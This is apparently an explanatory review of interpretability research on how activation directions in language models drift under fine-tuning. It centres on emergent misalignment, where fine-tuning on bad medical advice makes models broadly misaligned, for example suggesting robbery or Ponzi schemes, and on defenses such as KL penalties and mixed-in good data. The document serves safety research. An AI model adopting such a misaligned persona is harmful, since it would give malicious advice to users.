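# Why general directions in a model's representation space may be more stable than narrow ones under fine-tuning

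## Directions, fine-tuning and the origin of the question

In research on large language models, a direction is a vector in the space of a model's internal activations along which a concept or behaviour varies, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model refuses a request. A general direction has an effect across many subjects or situations, while a narrow one affects a single subject or applies under a single condition, such as giving bad advice only about medicine. Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset, can create directions, strengthen them, rotate them or leave them unchanged. A 2025 experiment suggested that a general direction withstands disturbance better than a narrow one, but it is uncertain whether this is true in general and why it would be.

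### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers, the embedding, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list through a linear projection, does its calculation and adds the result back. At any depth, the list is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. An activation here means the list of numbers in the stream for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

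Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector that layer 10 writes is still present at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. This is why adding a vector by hand in the middle of a model can change its output. The individual coordinates of the stream aren't special, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions.

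The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that concepts correspond to directions, and it has exceptions. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) accepts the hypothesis for many concepts but cites the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle, as an exception.

### Finding a direction and using it

The usual method is the difference of means. One collects texts that show a property and texts that do not, averages the activations of each set, and subtracts:

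$$d = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h(x_j^-)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$ at a chosen layer and token, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of texts with and without the property. For example, suppose activations had only two entries. Three true statements give (4, 5), (5, 7) and (6, 6), with mean (5, 6). Three false ones give (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

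The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, but it keeps accidental differences. If the true statements were all about cities and the false ones all about animals, the result would mix truth with subject matter. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, guard against this by using pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists other methods, including subtraction within a single pair of prompts and principal component analysis (a search for the axis of greatest variation) over many such differences.

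A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from an activation. Here, it multiplies the activation by the direction entry by entry and adds up the products. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), the true statements above score 6.4, 8.6 and 8.4 and the false ones 1.4, 3.6 and 3.4. A cut-off at 5.3, halfway between the two averages, sorts all six correctly. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs. Adding five times (0.6, 0.8) moves the false statement at (2, 3) to (5, 7), the position of one of the true statements, and the later layers compute from the new activation. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used a truthfulness direction in both ways in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*: as the weights of a probe, and as a vector added or subtracted to flip a model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

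Panickssery and colleagues found directions for seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 models and added them with a positive or negative multiplier at every token after the user's prompt. One behaviour was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, adding twice the sycophancy vector produced a reply calling this a great idea, while subtracting twice the vector produced a reply saying the model could not recommend such a diet. Larger multipliers made the text worse.

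A direction that is good for reading a feature need not be the best one for steering. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared difference-of-means probes with logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier. The two were about equally accurate, but the difference of means found directions with more causal influence on the model's output. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the sets, tilting it to avoid interference from other features that overlap with truth. Marks and Tegmark also give a correction for the spread of points within each set, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-set covariance matrix. Applied to the six points in the toy example, this correction turns (3, 4) into (2, 5), which shows that such a tilt can be about 15 degrees.

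So the same model can yield two rather different "truth directions" with no training in between. Braun (2026) found something similar in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, where seven types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in distinct directions for the same behaviour but steered about equally well overall. Steering also varied a good deal from one example to the next, and was more reliable where the difference vectors from individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. Part of the angle between a direction found before fine-tuning and one found after it may therefore come from the method or the prompts.

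### What fine-tuning, an adapter and a trained vector change

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. Steering a model while it runs doesn't change them, so removing the added vector restores the original model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe this in *LoRA* as a move from weights $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Delta\Phi$ has as many entries as the model has weights, about 175 billion for GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time.

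Their alternative, the LoRA adapter, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two small matrices beside it. For an input $x$ the output becomes

$$W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is the rank. For a square matrix of width 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192. Hu and colleagues start $B$ at zero so that training begins from the unaltered model. They report that a rank of one or two can be enough in GPT-3, even where the full rank is 12,288.

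In a rank-1 adapter, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ is a single column $b$, so the added term is $b$ multiplied by the number $a \cdot x$. The adapter adds $b$ in proportion to how far the input lies along $a$, so its effect can be large on some inputs and close to zero on others. A rank-32 adapter has up to 32 such pairs of directions.

A trained steering vector is simpler still. One adds a vector $v$ at one layer and finds its entries by training rather than by averaging activations. Training adjusts only $v$, with all the weights frozen, until the model reproduces the fine-tuning examples. Because $v$ is the same for every text, it can't encode a condition such as "only if the question is medical". It can still have a narrow effect because the later layers are not linear, so adding $v$ may produce a response in a medical context but not in a cooking context. The condition then depends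 on how the rest of the model already processes the sum of $v$ and the activations it is added to.

### Emergent misalignment and the question it left

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow subject. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and got malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank,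 starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers instead of giving it answers to copy, had the same effect. With natural human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only where the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found it after training on human-written chemistry answers, and they describe it as broad but uneven across test questions.

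Bad answers to medical questions are equally consistent with a model that gives bad advice about everything and one that gives bad advice only about medicine. In 2025 researchers trained both kinds, using an added penalty to force the narrow one. The general solution reached a lower training loss (a better fit to the examples) with a smaller change to the model, and it lost less of that fit under random noise. The researchers took this as a reason why ordinary fine-tuning ends in the general solution. They acknowledged that they could not yet explain why the general vector is more stable, or why models have such a broad and efficient representation of misalignment to begin with.

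Zhang and colleagues later tried to avoid the general solution by varying the learning schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps rises and falls. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on risky financial advice, and looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another while staying better aligned elsewhere. They found no substantial case, and the largest gap shrank as they sampled more answers, as it would if it were noise. They note that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions with the same fault. Either way, the general outcome looks hard to avoid by accident, at least with this one model and dataset, but the result doesn't explain why that outcome is stable.

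### Four meanings of "general"

The question is difficult partly because "general" has at least four meanings in this literature. A direction that is general in one sense is often general in the others, but not necessarily.

In the medical-advice experiment, "general" means *unconditional*, because the general model gives bad advice whatever the question. The narrow model gives bad advice only under a certain condition, so it must also correctly distinguish the cases where that condition holds.

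A direction's *coverage* is the range of subjects it works on. Marks and Tegmark tested whether a truth probe trained on one kind of statement works on others, such as statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words or the relative size of numbers, and statements containing "not" or "and". A direction that works on all of these has wide coverage, but it could still be conditional. Refusal is an example, because a well-trained assistant refuses harmful requests on any subject but should refuse only harmful ones.

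A concept can also be general because it is high in a *hierarchy*, as "animal" is above "dog". Marks and Tegmark suggest that models develop such levels as they get larger. In the smallest Llama 2 model they examined, statements about which of two numbers is larger clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. The two kinds of statement shared a direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model. These results are visualisations, so they show that a common axis exists but not that the model computes truth in steps. Height in a hierarchy is also distinct from coverage, since formal tone can occur in a text on any subject, but medicine and law are not kinds of formal tone.

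In the fourth sense, *early formation*, a direction is general if it formed in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, which uses raw text and comes before the model is trained to act as an assistant. Du and colleagues use the word partly in this way when they class the internal representation of truthfulness among the "general abilities" that develop mostly in pretraining. The leading account of emergent misalignment makes a similar assumption. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) summarises that account as the claim that models acquire directions for misaligned personas in pretraining and that fine-tuning on harmful data amplifies them. When Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced the relevant directions back to a sample of one million web documents, they found recurring stories of villains and domination. This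 fits the account, though a matching document does not show when a direction formed. A direction that forms early is also not necessarily broad, since a model could well acquire a direction for a single common word long before it acquires one for truth.

The evidence on stability covers these meanings unevenly. The medical-advice experiment varies the first, keeping the behaviour the same and changing only the condition. Studies that follow persona directions from early pretraining onward are relevant to the fourth. Comparisons of truthfulness with refusal are harder to place, because both directions cover many subjects. If truthfulness survives assistant training and refusal does not, wide coverage cannot explain the difference.

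## What it would mean for a direction to be stable

Saying that truthfulness "survives" assistant training could mean that its direction still points the same way, that a probe trained beforehand still detects it, or that the model still behaves as it did. Any one of these can hold without the others. Researchers use at least five measures of stability: drift, transfer, perturbation robustness, reversion, and the survival of edits to the weights.

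### Drift and transfer

Drift is the angle $\theta$ between a direction found before fine-tuning, $d_0$, and the same direction found again afterwards, $d_1$. Researchers usually report its cosine:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d_0 \cdot d_1}{\|d_0\|\,\|d_1\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the direction has not moved, and a cosine of 0 means the old and new directions are at right angles. If fine-tuning moved the toy truth direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.96 and the drift about 16 degrees.

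Directions from two models can be compared only in a shared coordinate system. A fine-tuned model largely inherits its coordinates from its base model, but two models trained from scratch have no coordinates in common. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites earlier work in which directions for detecting a hidden trigger carried over between models with the same base, but not between models with different ones. Tsatsos also divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation in each coordinate, which puts the two directions on the same scale.

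The cosine does not measure length, so a direction could keep a cosine of 1 while the difference between the two groups of activations shrinks to almost nothing. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) shifted several concept directions and also compressed them, moving the two groups closer together.

Transfer means that the old direction still works after fine-tuning without being updated. To test a probe for transfer, one applies the base model's probe unchanged to the fine-tuned model. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Tsatsos compares this score with the probe's AUC on the base model and with the AUC of a fresh probe trained on the fine-tuned model. If the fresh probe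 also fails, the old probe failed because the property has become harder to read from that layer, not because of the old direction.

For steering, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, measure transfer as

$$\Delta = s(M \text{ with } d_0 \text{ added}) - s(M)$$

where $M$ is the later model and $s$ is a score from 0 to 100 that another model gives its replies for how strongly they show a trait. They scale the added vector to the typical length of an activation in the model they are steering, because that length changes a good deal during training and a fixed push would otherwise be strong in one version and weak in another.

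A probe trained before fine-tuning can still work after the direction drifts. If the direction turns by 30 degrees into a part of the space where the examples hardly vary, the old probe still picks up cos 30°, or 87 percent, of the separation between the groups, which may be enough to tell them apart. Tsatsos found rotations of 17 to 35 degrees with almost no change in AUC.

A probe can also fail without any drift. Suppose fine-tuning adds (2, 2) to every activation in the toy example. The difference of means stays the same, but every score rises by 2.8. The three false statements now score 4.2, 6.4 and 6.2, so the old cut-off of 5.3 labels two of them true. The AUC is still perfect, because every true statement scores above every false one.

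### How large a cosine has to be

People used to two or three dimensions will read a cosine of 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees, as hardly any relation at all. In a space with thousands of dimensions it is a strong one. Take one unit vector as the first axis and draw a second at random. Their cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and none of them is special, so each square averages $1/n$. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

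$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{and for } n = 4096: \quad \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

About 95 percent of random pairs of directions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. A cosine of 0.3 is 19 times the typical value, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The two vectors are still far from identical, since only 9 percent of the squared length of one lies along the other. Adding a vector of length 10 along the first direction would move an activation 3 units along the second and 9.5 units perpendicular to it. Those 3 units may be enough to steer the model if the perpendicular part has little effect on later layers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found cosines near 0.3 between their earliest persona vectors and the final ones, and the early vectors still steered the finished assistant.

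The typical cosine of 0.016 between random directions depends on the number of dimensions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes each fine-tuning run by seven numbers, one per trait, and finds the main direction of change among the runs. When the traits were extracted with different or reworded prompts, the resulting direction had a cosine of at least 0.91 with the original. This is a sensible check, but in seven dimensions the typical cosine between random directions is already 0.38.

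Random vectors are also a lenient standard, because the directions researchers extract are not random. In the same trait study, traits on the aligned side had cosines of −0.20 to −0.45 with traits on the misaligned side. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.69 between the directions for "angry" and "happy" at one layer of Moshi, a speech model with 4,096-dimensional activations. So a cosine of 0.3 between an old and a new direction shows that they are related, but it can't by itself show that they represent the same concept.

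### The gap between two measurements of the same model

Two estimates of a direction in the same model will differ if they come from different examples. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* by estimating what they call a split-half reliability ceiling. They split the examples in two, find the direction in each half, and treat the cosine between the two directions, instead of 1, as the highest value to expect.

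A simple model shows how low the ceiling can be. Suppose each pair of examples gives the true difference $\delta$ plus noise, and let $v$ be the variance of the noise, summed over all coordinates, divided by the squared length of $\delta$. In a high-dimensional space, the noise in one set is nearly perpendicular to the noise in another. It lengthens both estimates without making them agree any better. For two separate sets of $n$ pairs,

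$$\cos(d_a, d_b) \approx \frac{1}{1 + v/n}$$

If $v$ is 9, two sets of 500 pairs give a cosine similarity of 0.98, two sets of 100 give 0.92, and two sets of 20 give 0.69. The last corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, without any further training of the model.

Braun tested how many example pairs it takes to get a stable direction for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, he computed a reference direction from 500 pairs and compared it with directions computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size. Most behaviours passed a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, and he concluded that about 150 pairs were enough for most of them. For work on drift, this test somewhat overstates stability, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs and so share examples with the reference. Under the simple model above, a behaviour that just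 reaches 0.9 in Braun's test at 100 pairs would reach only about 0.76 between two separate sets of 100, an angle of about 40 degrees.

Many examples do not help if they come from few sources. Kuli had 800 clips per emotion, but from only ten speakers. When he built each direction from five speakers and compared it with the direction from the other five, the agreement was only 0.65 for "angry" and 0.60 for "happy". The agreement between "angry" from one half and "surprise" from the other was also 0.60, nearly as high as between the two "angry" directions. Adding more clips from the same ten people would probably not have changed these values much. The equivalent for text would be thousands of prompts written from a handful of templates. The procedure carries over to text models, but the values may not, since this is a single-author preprint on one speech model.

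If the examples before and after fine-tuning are different, one can correct for the noise. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the cosines between two separate sets, of the same size as the ones used to measure drift, in the old and the new model. Then

$$\cos\theta_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\cos\theta_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_0\, r_1}}$$

An observed cosine of 0.70 between a direction in the original model and the same direction in the fine-tuned model suggests a drift of 46 degrees. But if separate estimates of the direction within each model have a cosine of only 0.76, correcting for that estimation noise raises the value to 0.92, or about 23 degrees.

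Tsatsos uses the same prompts in both models, which removes much of the problem because an unchanged model then gives a cosine of exactly 1. Moskvoretskii and colleagues can't do this because each of their models has to write its own examples. They ask for 100 replies per persona and keep only the coherent ones that show the trait. Fewer replies pass early in training, so the early directions are computed from fewer examples, and some of the gap between 0.3 and 1 may be noise.

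### Why narrow directions can look less stable than they are

Differences in sample size can distort a comparison of broad and narrow directions. A researcher might easily collect 500 varied examples of bad advice but find only 20 suitable examples about one particular illness. With $v$ equal to 9 in both cases, two estimates of the broad direction from separate samples of that size would have a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.69 for the narrow direction. If the researcher reported only the drift measured with new examples after fine-tuning, the narrow direction would seem to have moved much further, even if neither had moved.

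A narrow direction is also often a smaller difference. Isolating "bad advice, but only on medicine" means subtracting what bad medical advice shares with bad advice on other topics. Suppose the shift for bad advice in general has length 10 and the part specific to medicine has length 3, with the same noise around each. Since $v$ is inversely proportional to the squared length, it rises from 9 for the general direction to 100 for the medical one, and the expected agreement at 100 pairs falls from 0.92 to 0.50. The medical direction would need about 11 times as many pairs to be measured equally well.

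The variety of the examples matters too, because $v$ grows as the individual differences disagree more. If a narrow set mixes several formats, or several kinds of mistake, its direction will look unstable. Braun found that directions settled more slowly for behaviours whose examples disagreed. Such disagreement also makes steering less reliable, and it may mean that the model has no single direction for the behaviour, in which case more data may not help. The type of prompt also has an effect. When prompts had instructions at the start and no answer filled in at the end, directions from only 10 pairs had cosines above 0.9 with the reference for most behaviours.

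A direction can also look more stable than it is. If it is estimated from twenty near-copies of one medical question, the estimates from the two halves will agree closely because both halves contain the same accidental features. A fair test would use equally many and equally varied examples for the general and narrow directions, and report the split-half ceiling for each.

### Disturbing a solution and releasing it

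Perturbation robustness avoids the estimation problem, because it starts from a vector or adapter that the researcher has trained and therefore knows exactly. The 2025 medical-advice study, *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, mixes noise into the trained numbers $x$ as follows:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y, \qquad y \perp x$$

Here $y$ is random and perpendicular to $x$. If $y$ has the same length as $x$, so does $x'$, and only the orientation changes. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the cosine between $x$ and $x'$ is 0.8. The resulting rise in loss on the training examples shows how precisely the solution has to be set to work.

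Reversion is about further training. The researcher first holds the model in a solution by adding a penalty to the loss,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's outputs on other subjects have moved from those of the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Then $\lambda$ goes to zero and training continues. If the model leaves for another solution, the first one was stable only under the constraint.

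These two tests can give different results. In 4,096 dimensions, a random disturbance typically has a cosine of only 0.016 with the direction in which training would push, so noise barely tests that direction. A solution on a long, gentle slope of the loss could tolerate a lot of noise and still move away once the penalty is removed. A solution at a narrow minimum would be sensitive to noise but would stay put under further training if the steps were small. Both results also depend on the training data, not only on the direction, because a different dataset gives a different loss.

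### An edit that stays while the behaviour returns

The fifth measure concerns a direction that somebody has deliberately strengthened or weakened in the weights. Researchers at Brunel University of London tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* with five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of their edits made replies shorter. They found a brevity direction $d$ by comparing prompts with and without an instruction to answer very briefly, and then changed matrices that write to the residual stream:

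$$W_{\text{steer}} = W_{\text{orig}} + a\, d\, d^{\top} W_{\text{orig}}$$

The row $d^{\top}W$ gives how strongly the matrix writes along $d$ for each of its inputs, and the edit multiplies that row by $1 + a$. The researchers used an automatic search to choose the strength $a$ for each layer, because strengthening every layer equally had produced broken text. They then fine-tuned all the weights on about 262,000 general instruction-following examples and measured the mean length of replies to 300 questions.

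| Model | Tokens before | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 |

Preservation is the share of the behavioural effect that is left after fine-tuning:

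$$P = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{ft}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{steer}}}$$

The three lengths $L$ are those before the edit, after fine-tuning and after the edit. For Qwen3-14B this gives (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 4.0 / 13.7 = 0.29, so 71 percent of the effect has gone. The loss is fewer than ten tokens because this model's replies were already short. None of the five models is close to the average of 0.73. In the three Llama models the effect survived in full or grew, and in SOLAR it disappeared. Brevity applies to questions on any subject, but that breadth did not preserve the effect in Qwen3-14B or SOLAR.

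The table may also combine the effect of the edit with that of the training data. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers did not report reply lengths in models without the edit, so the training data could have caused the extra shortening in two of the Llama models. They did include this control for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where replies averaged 59.4 tokens in the edited models and 95.9 in the unedited ones, so the edit was clearly still shortening replies.

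The recovery ratio applies the same idea to the weights:

$$\rho = \frac{\|d^{\top}W_{\text{ft}}\| - \|d^{\top}W_{\text{steer}}\|}{\|d^{\top}W_{\text{orig}}\| - \|d^{\top}W_{\text{steer}}\|}$$

The fraction of an edit that fine-tuning undoes is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if the original strength, measured as the length of $d^{\top}W$, has returned. Suppose $d^{\top}W$ is (10, 0) and the edit changes it to (14, 0). A fine-tuning update of (−0.2, 0) reduces the length to 13.8, and (13.8 − 14) / (10 − 14) = 0.05, so the update undoes 5 percent of the edit. An equally large update of (0, 0.2) leaves the length at about 14.001 and undoes none of it.

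Across all 20 runs, the mean of $\rho$ was 0.4 percent, and no run reached 2 percent. When the edit for brevity was followed by supervised fine-tuning, $\rho$ was at most 0.1 percent, even though SOLAR's replies had returned to their full length. A safety-related behaviour could also return while the edit stayed almost intact. Recovery of the behaviour and recovery of the weights were not significantly correlated across the runs (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

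The 0.4 percent does not show that the direction is very stable, because fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly in any direction. Along the brevity direction, supervised fine-tuning moved them by about 1.35 percent of their original strength, which was 1.65 times the change along a random direction. If the edit had strengthened the direction by half, even a perfectly aimed update of that size could have undone less than 3 percent of the edit. The edit was therefore almost certain to survive, and it is more informative that changes this small cancelled its effect in two of the models. The Brunel researchers suggest that the behaviour came back through other pathways, but they did not trace any or check whether steering along the old direction still worked.

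They also did not extract the brevity direction again after fine-tuning, so its drift is unknown. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* did remeasure directions after training, and found that their changes correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concept-behaviour pairs. The two findings are compatible because an edit can remain in the weights while the activations associated with the behaviour come to differ along another direction.

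## A general and a narrow solution to the same task: bad medical advice

The Brunel researchers chose the brevity direction and wrote it into the weights, but in the medical-advice experiment training had to find a direction, and at least two would fit the data. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an online research forum post by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, compares the general and narrow solutions on how well each fits the data for its size, how robust it is to noise, and whether it reverts.

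### Training a model to misbehave only on medicine

GPT-4o wrote medical questions on 12 topics, with a good answer and a subtly bad one for each question. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 of the bad answers and held out two topics for testing. The resulting model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of new medical questions, with no notable difference between the training topics and the held-out ones. It also gave misaligned answers to about 40 percent of questions unrelated to medicine, which makes it the general solution.

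The narrow solution was harder to get. The researchers first tried mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. When one example in six was bad, the model still became broadly misaligned. The broad misalignment disappeared completely only at a dilution of 1 to 12, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time, so it had hardly learned the task.

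A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty on the model's behaviour outside medicine worked better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a question, a correct answer and an incorrect answer. The researchers applied the penalty to these parallel texts while training the model on the bad medical answers. This produced models that gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

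They trained a general and a narrow version of three add-ons: a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. They placed each one at layer 24 of a 48-layer model, probably Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Soligo, Turner and colleagues also used in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. In the discussion under the report, Soligo wrote that general misalignment was easiest to induce between layers 20 and 28. An adapter at layer 29, 30 or 31 could learn the narrow solution instead, but it then gave little bad medical advice, and rank-1 adapters above those layers did not work. Adapters on all layers at once gave results similar to those at layer 24.

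### Whether mixing in good data really fails

Two other groups have tested mixing against a KL penalty, and they disagree about how badly mixing does. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used only about 300 examples of good behaviour. Adding these to the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a much better trade-off between alignment and learning the task. Mixing in a more varied set of safety examples also worked better, so some of the failure was due to the choice of examples.

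A commenter asked why the gap was so large. If the original model wrote the good answers, then on average, training on them pulls the fine-tuned model back towards the original exactly as a KL penalty does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_0}\left[-\log q(a)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q) + H(p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model's distribution over answers $a$, $q$ is the fine-tuned model's, and the entropy $H(p_0)$ does not depend on the fine-tuning. A sampled answer contains only one token at each position, while the penalty compares the probabilities of all possible tokens. A model trained on 300 sampled answers could memorise them and still change everything else. The penalty in the medical-advice experiment also covered bad answers about finance and other fields, so it directly kept those answers as unlikely as they were before fine-tuning.

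Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found mixing much more effective. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of harmful medical advice and added good examples equal to 5 percent of the data. In one version, they picked the good examples at random from a general dataset. In another, they left out refusals and picked examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did.

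| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| With 5% random good data | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| With 5% good data written by the original model | 4.92% | 52.23% |
| With 5% selected good data | 1.48% | 52.35% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The penalty looks worse here than in the medical-advice experiment, but Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the medical training data itself, so it directly opposed what the model was supposed to learn. Good answers from the original model did no better than other random ones, which suggests their origin does not explain the gap the commenter asked about.

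Surprisingly, 5 percent of good data had a large effect in one study, while five parts in six were not enough in another. The models, data and tests all differed. Soligo, Turner and colleagues also wanted a model with no general misalignment at all, and the first study's 4.42 percent would not have met that standard. Still, it is too strong to say that mixing in good data fails. The general solution gets nothing wrong on the medical examples alone, but when the data include well-chosen examples that it does get wrong, training can end much closer to the narrow solution without any penalty. The preference for the general solution therefore depends on the data lacking such examples.

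### Solutions that only looked narrow

With a weaker KL penalty, some models seemed narrow because they gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but broad misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. These models had learned the general direction, and the penalty had kept it too small to have a visible effect. For instance, suppose a vector has 3 units along the general direction, and broad misbehaviour starts at 8. The model shows no broad misbehaviour until the vector is tripled, which brings the general part to 9. Solutions trained under a stronger penalty stayed narrow when scaled up, and the researchers used only these in their comparisons. The low rates in the table above would be stronger evidence of narrow solutions if they stayed low under the same scaling.

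The researchers also trained narrow models without a penalty by repeating a handful of examples. About four examples were enough for a rank-1 adapter, and between 15 and 25 for a rank-32 adapter, although rank-1 adapters sometimes became broadly misaligned with just five. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all of their misaligned answers were in Mandarin. It's hard to call this a good narrow solution, because the models may have come closer to memorising a few answers than to learning to give bad medical advice.

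### Fit for a given size

To measure efficiency, the researchers scaled each trained vector or adapter by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each resulting norm. The narrow solutions typically reached their lowest loss at a larger norm than the general ones. Even at its best norm, a narrow solution always fitted the data worse than the general solution of the same type.

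One commenter thought the narrow solution's worse fit to the medical data was unsurprising, because only the narrow solution is trained with an added penalty, and there is no reason to expect a penalty to improve the fit. The result might otherwise seem strange, since more complex solutions usually fit their training data better than simpler ones and do worse on new data, whereas here the simpler, general solution fits the training data better too.

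The argument can be made exact. Let $x_0$ be the solution with the lowest task loss, and $x_\lambda$ the solution with the lowest sum of task loss and penalty. Then by definition

$$L_{\text{task}}(x_0) \le L_{\text{task}}(x_\lambda)$$

This holds for any penalty, including one unrelated to misalignment. Training runs may stop short of the true minimum, but the direction of the difference was predictable before the experiment.

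The size of the difference was not predictable. If the model could easily confine bad advice to medicine, the two losses would be nearly equal. The gap therefore suggests that confining it is hard, at least for these add-ons at layer 24. Turner suggested in the discussion that an imperfect "if medical" condition adds a lot to the loss when it fails. But the penalty also applies to harmless changes outside medicine. If the bad medical answers are shorter or blunter than the model's usual ones, the narrow solution has to confine that style to medicine as well. A useful control would be to train on correct medical advice with and without the same penalty. If the gap were just as large, it would reflect the difficulty of learning narrow changes in general and would be little evidence about misalignment.

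The difference in norm is more informative, because the inequality doesn't require the narrow solution to have the larger norm. The general solutions also moved the model's outputs about twice as far from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions. The penalty guarantees a difference of this kind only on other subjects. The researchers suggest that misalignment may lie along a direction that has an unusually large effect on later layers, which would explain why a shorter vector is enough for the general solution.

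### Noise and the size of the solution

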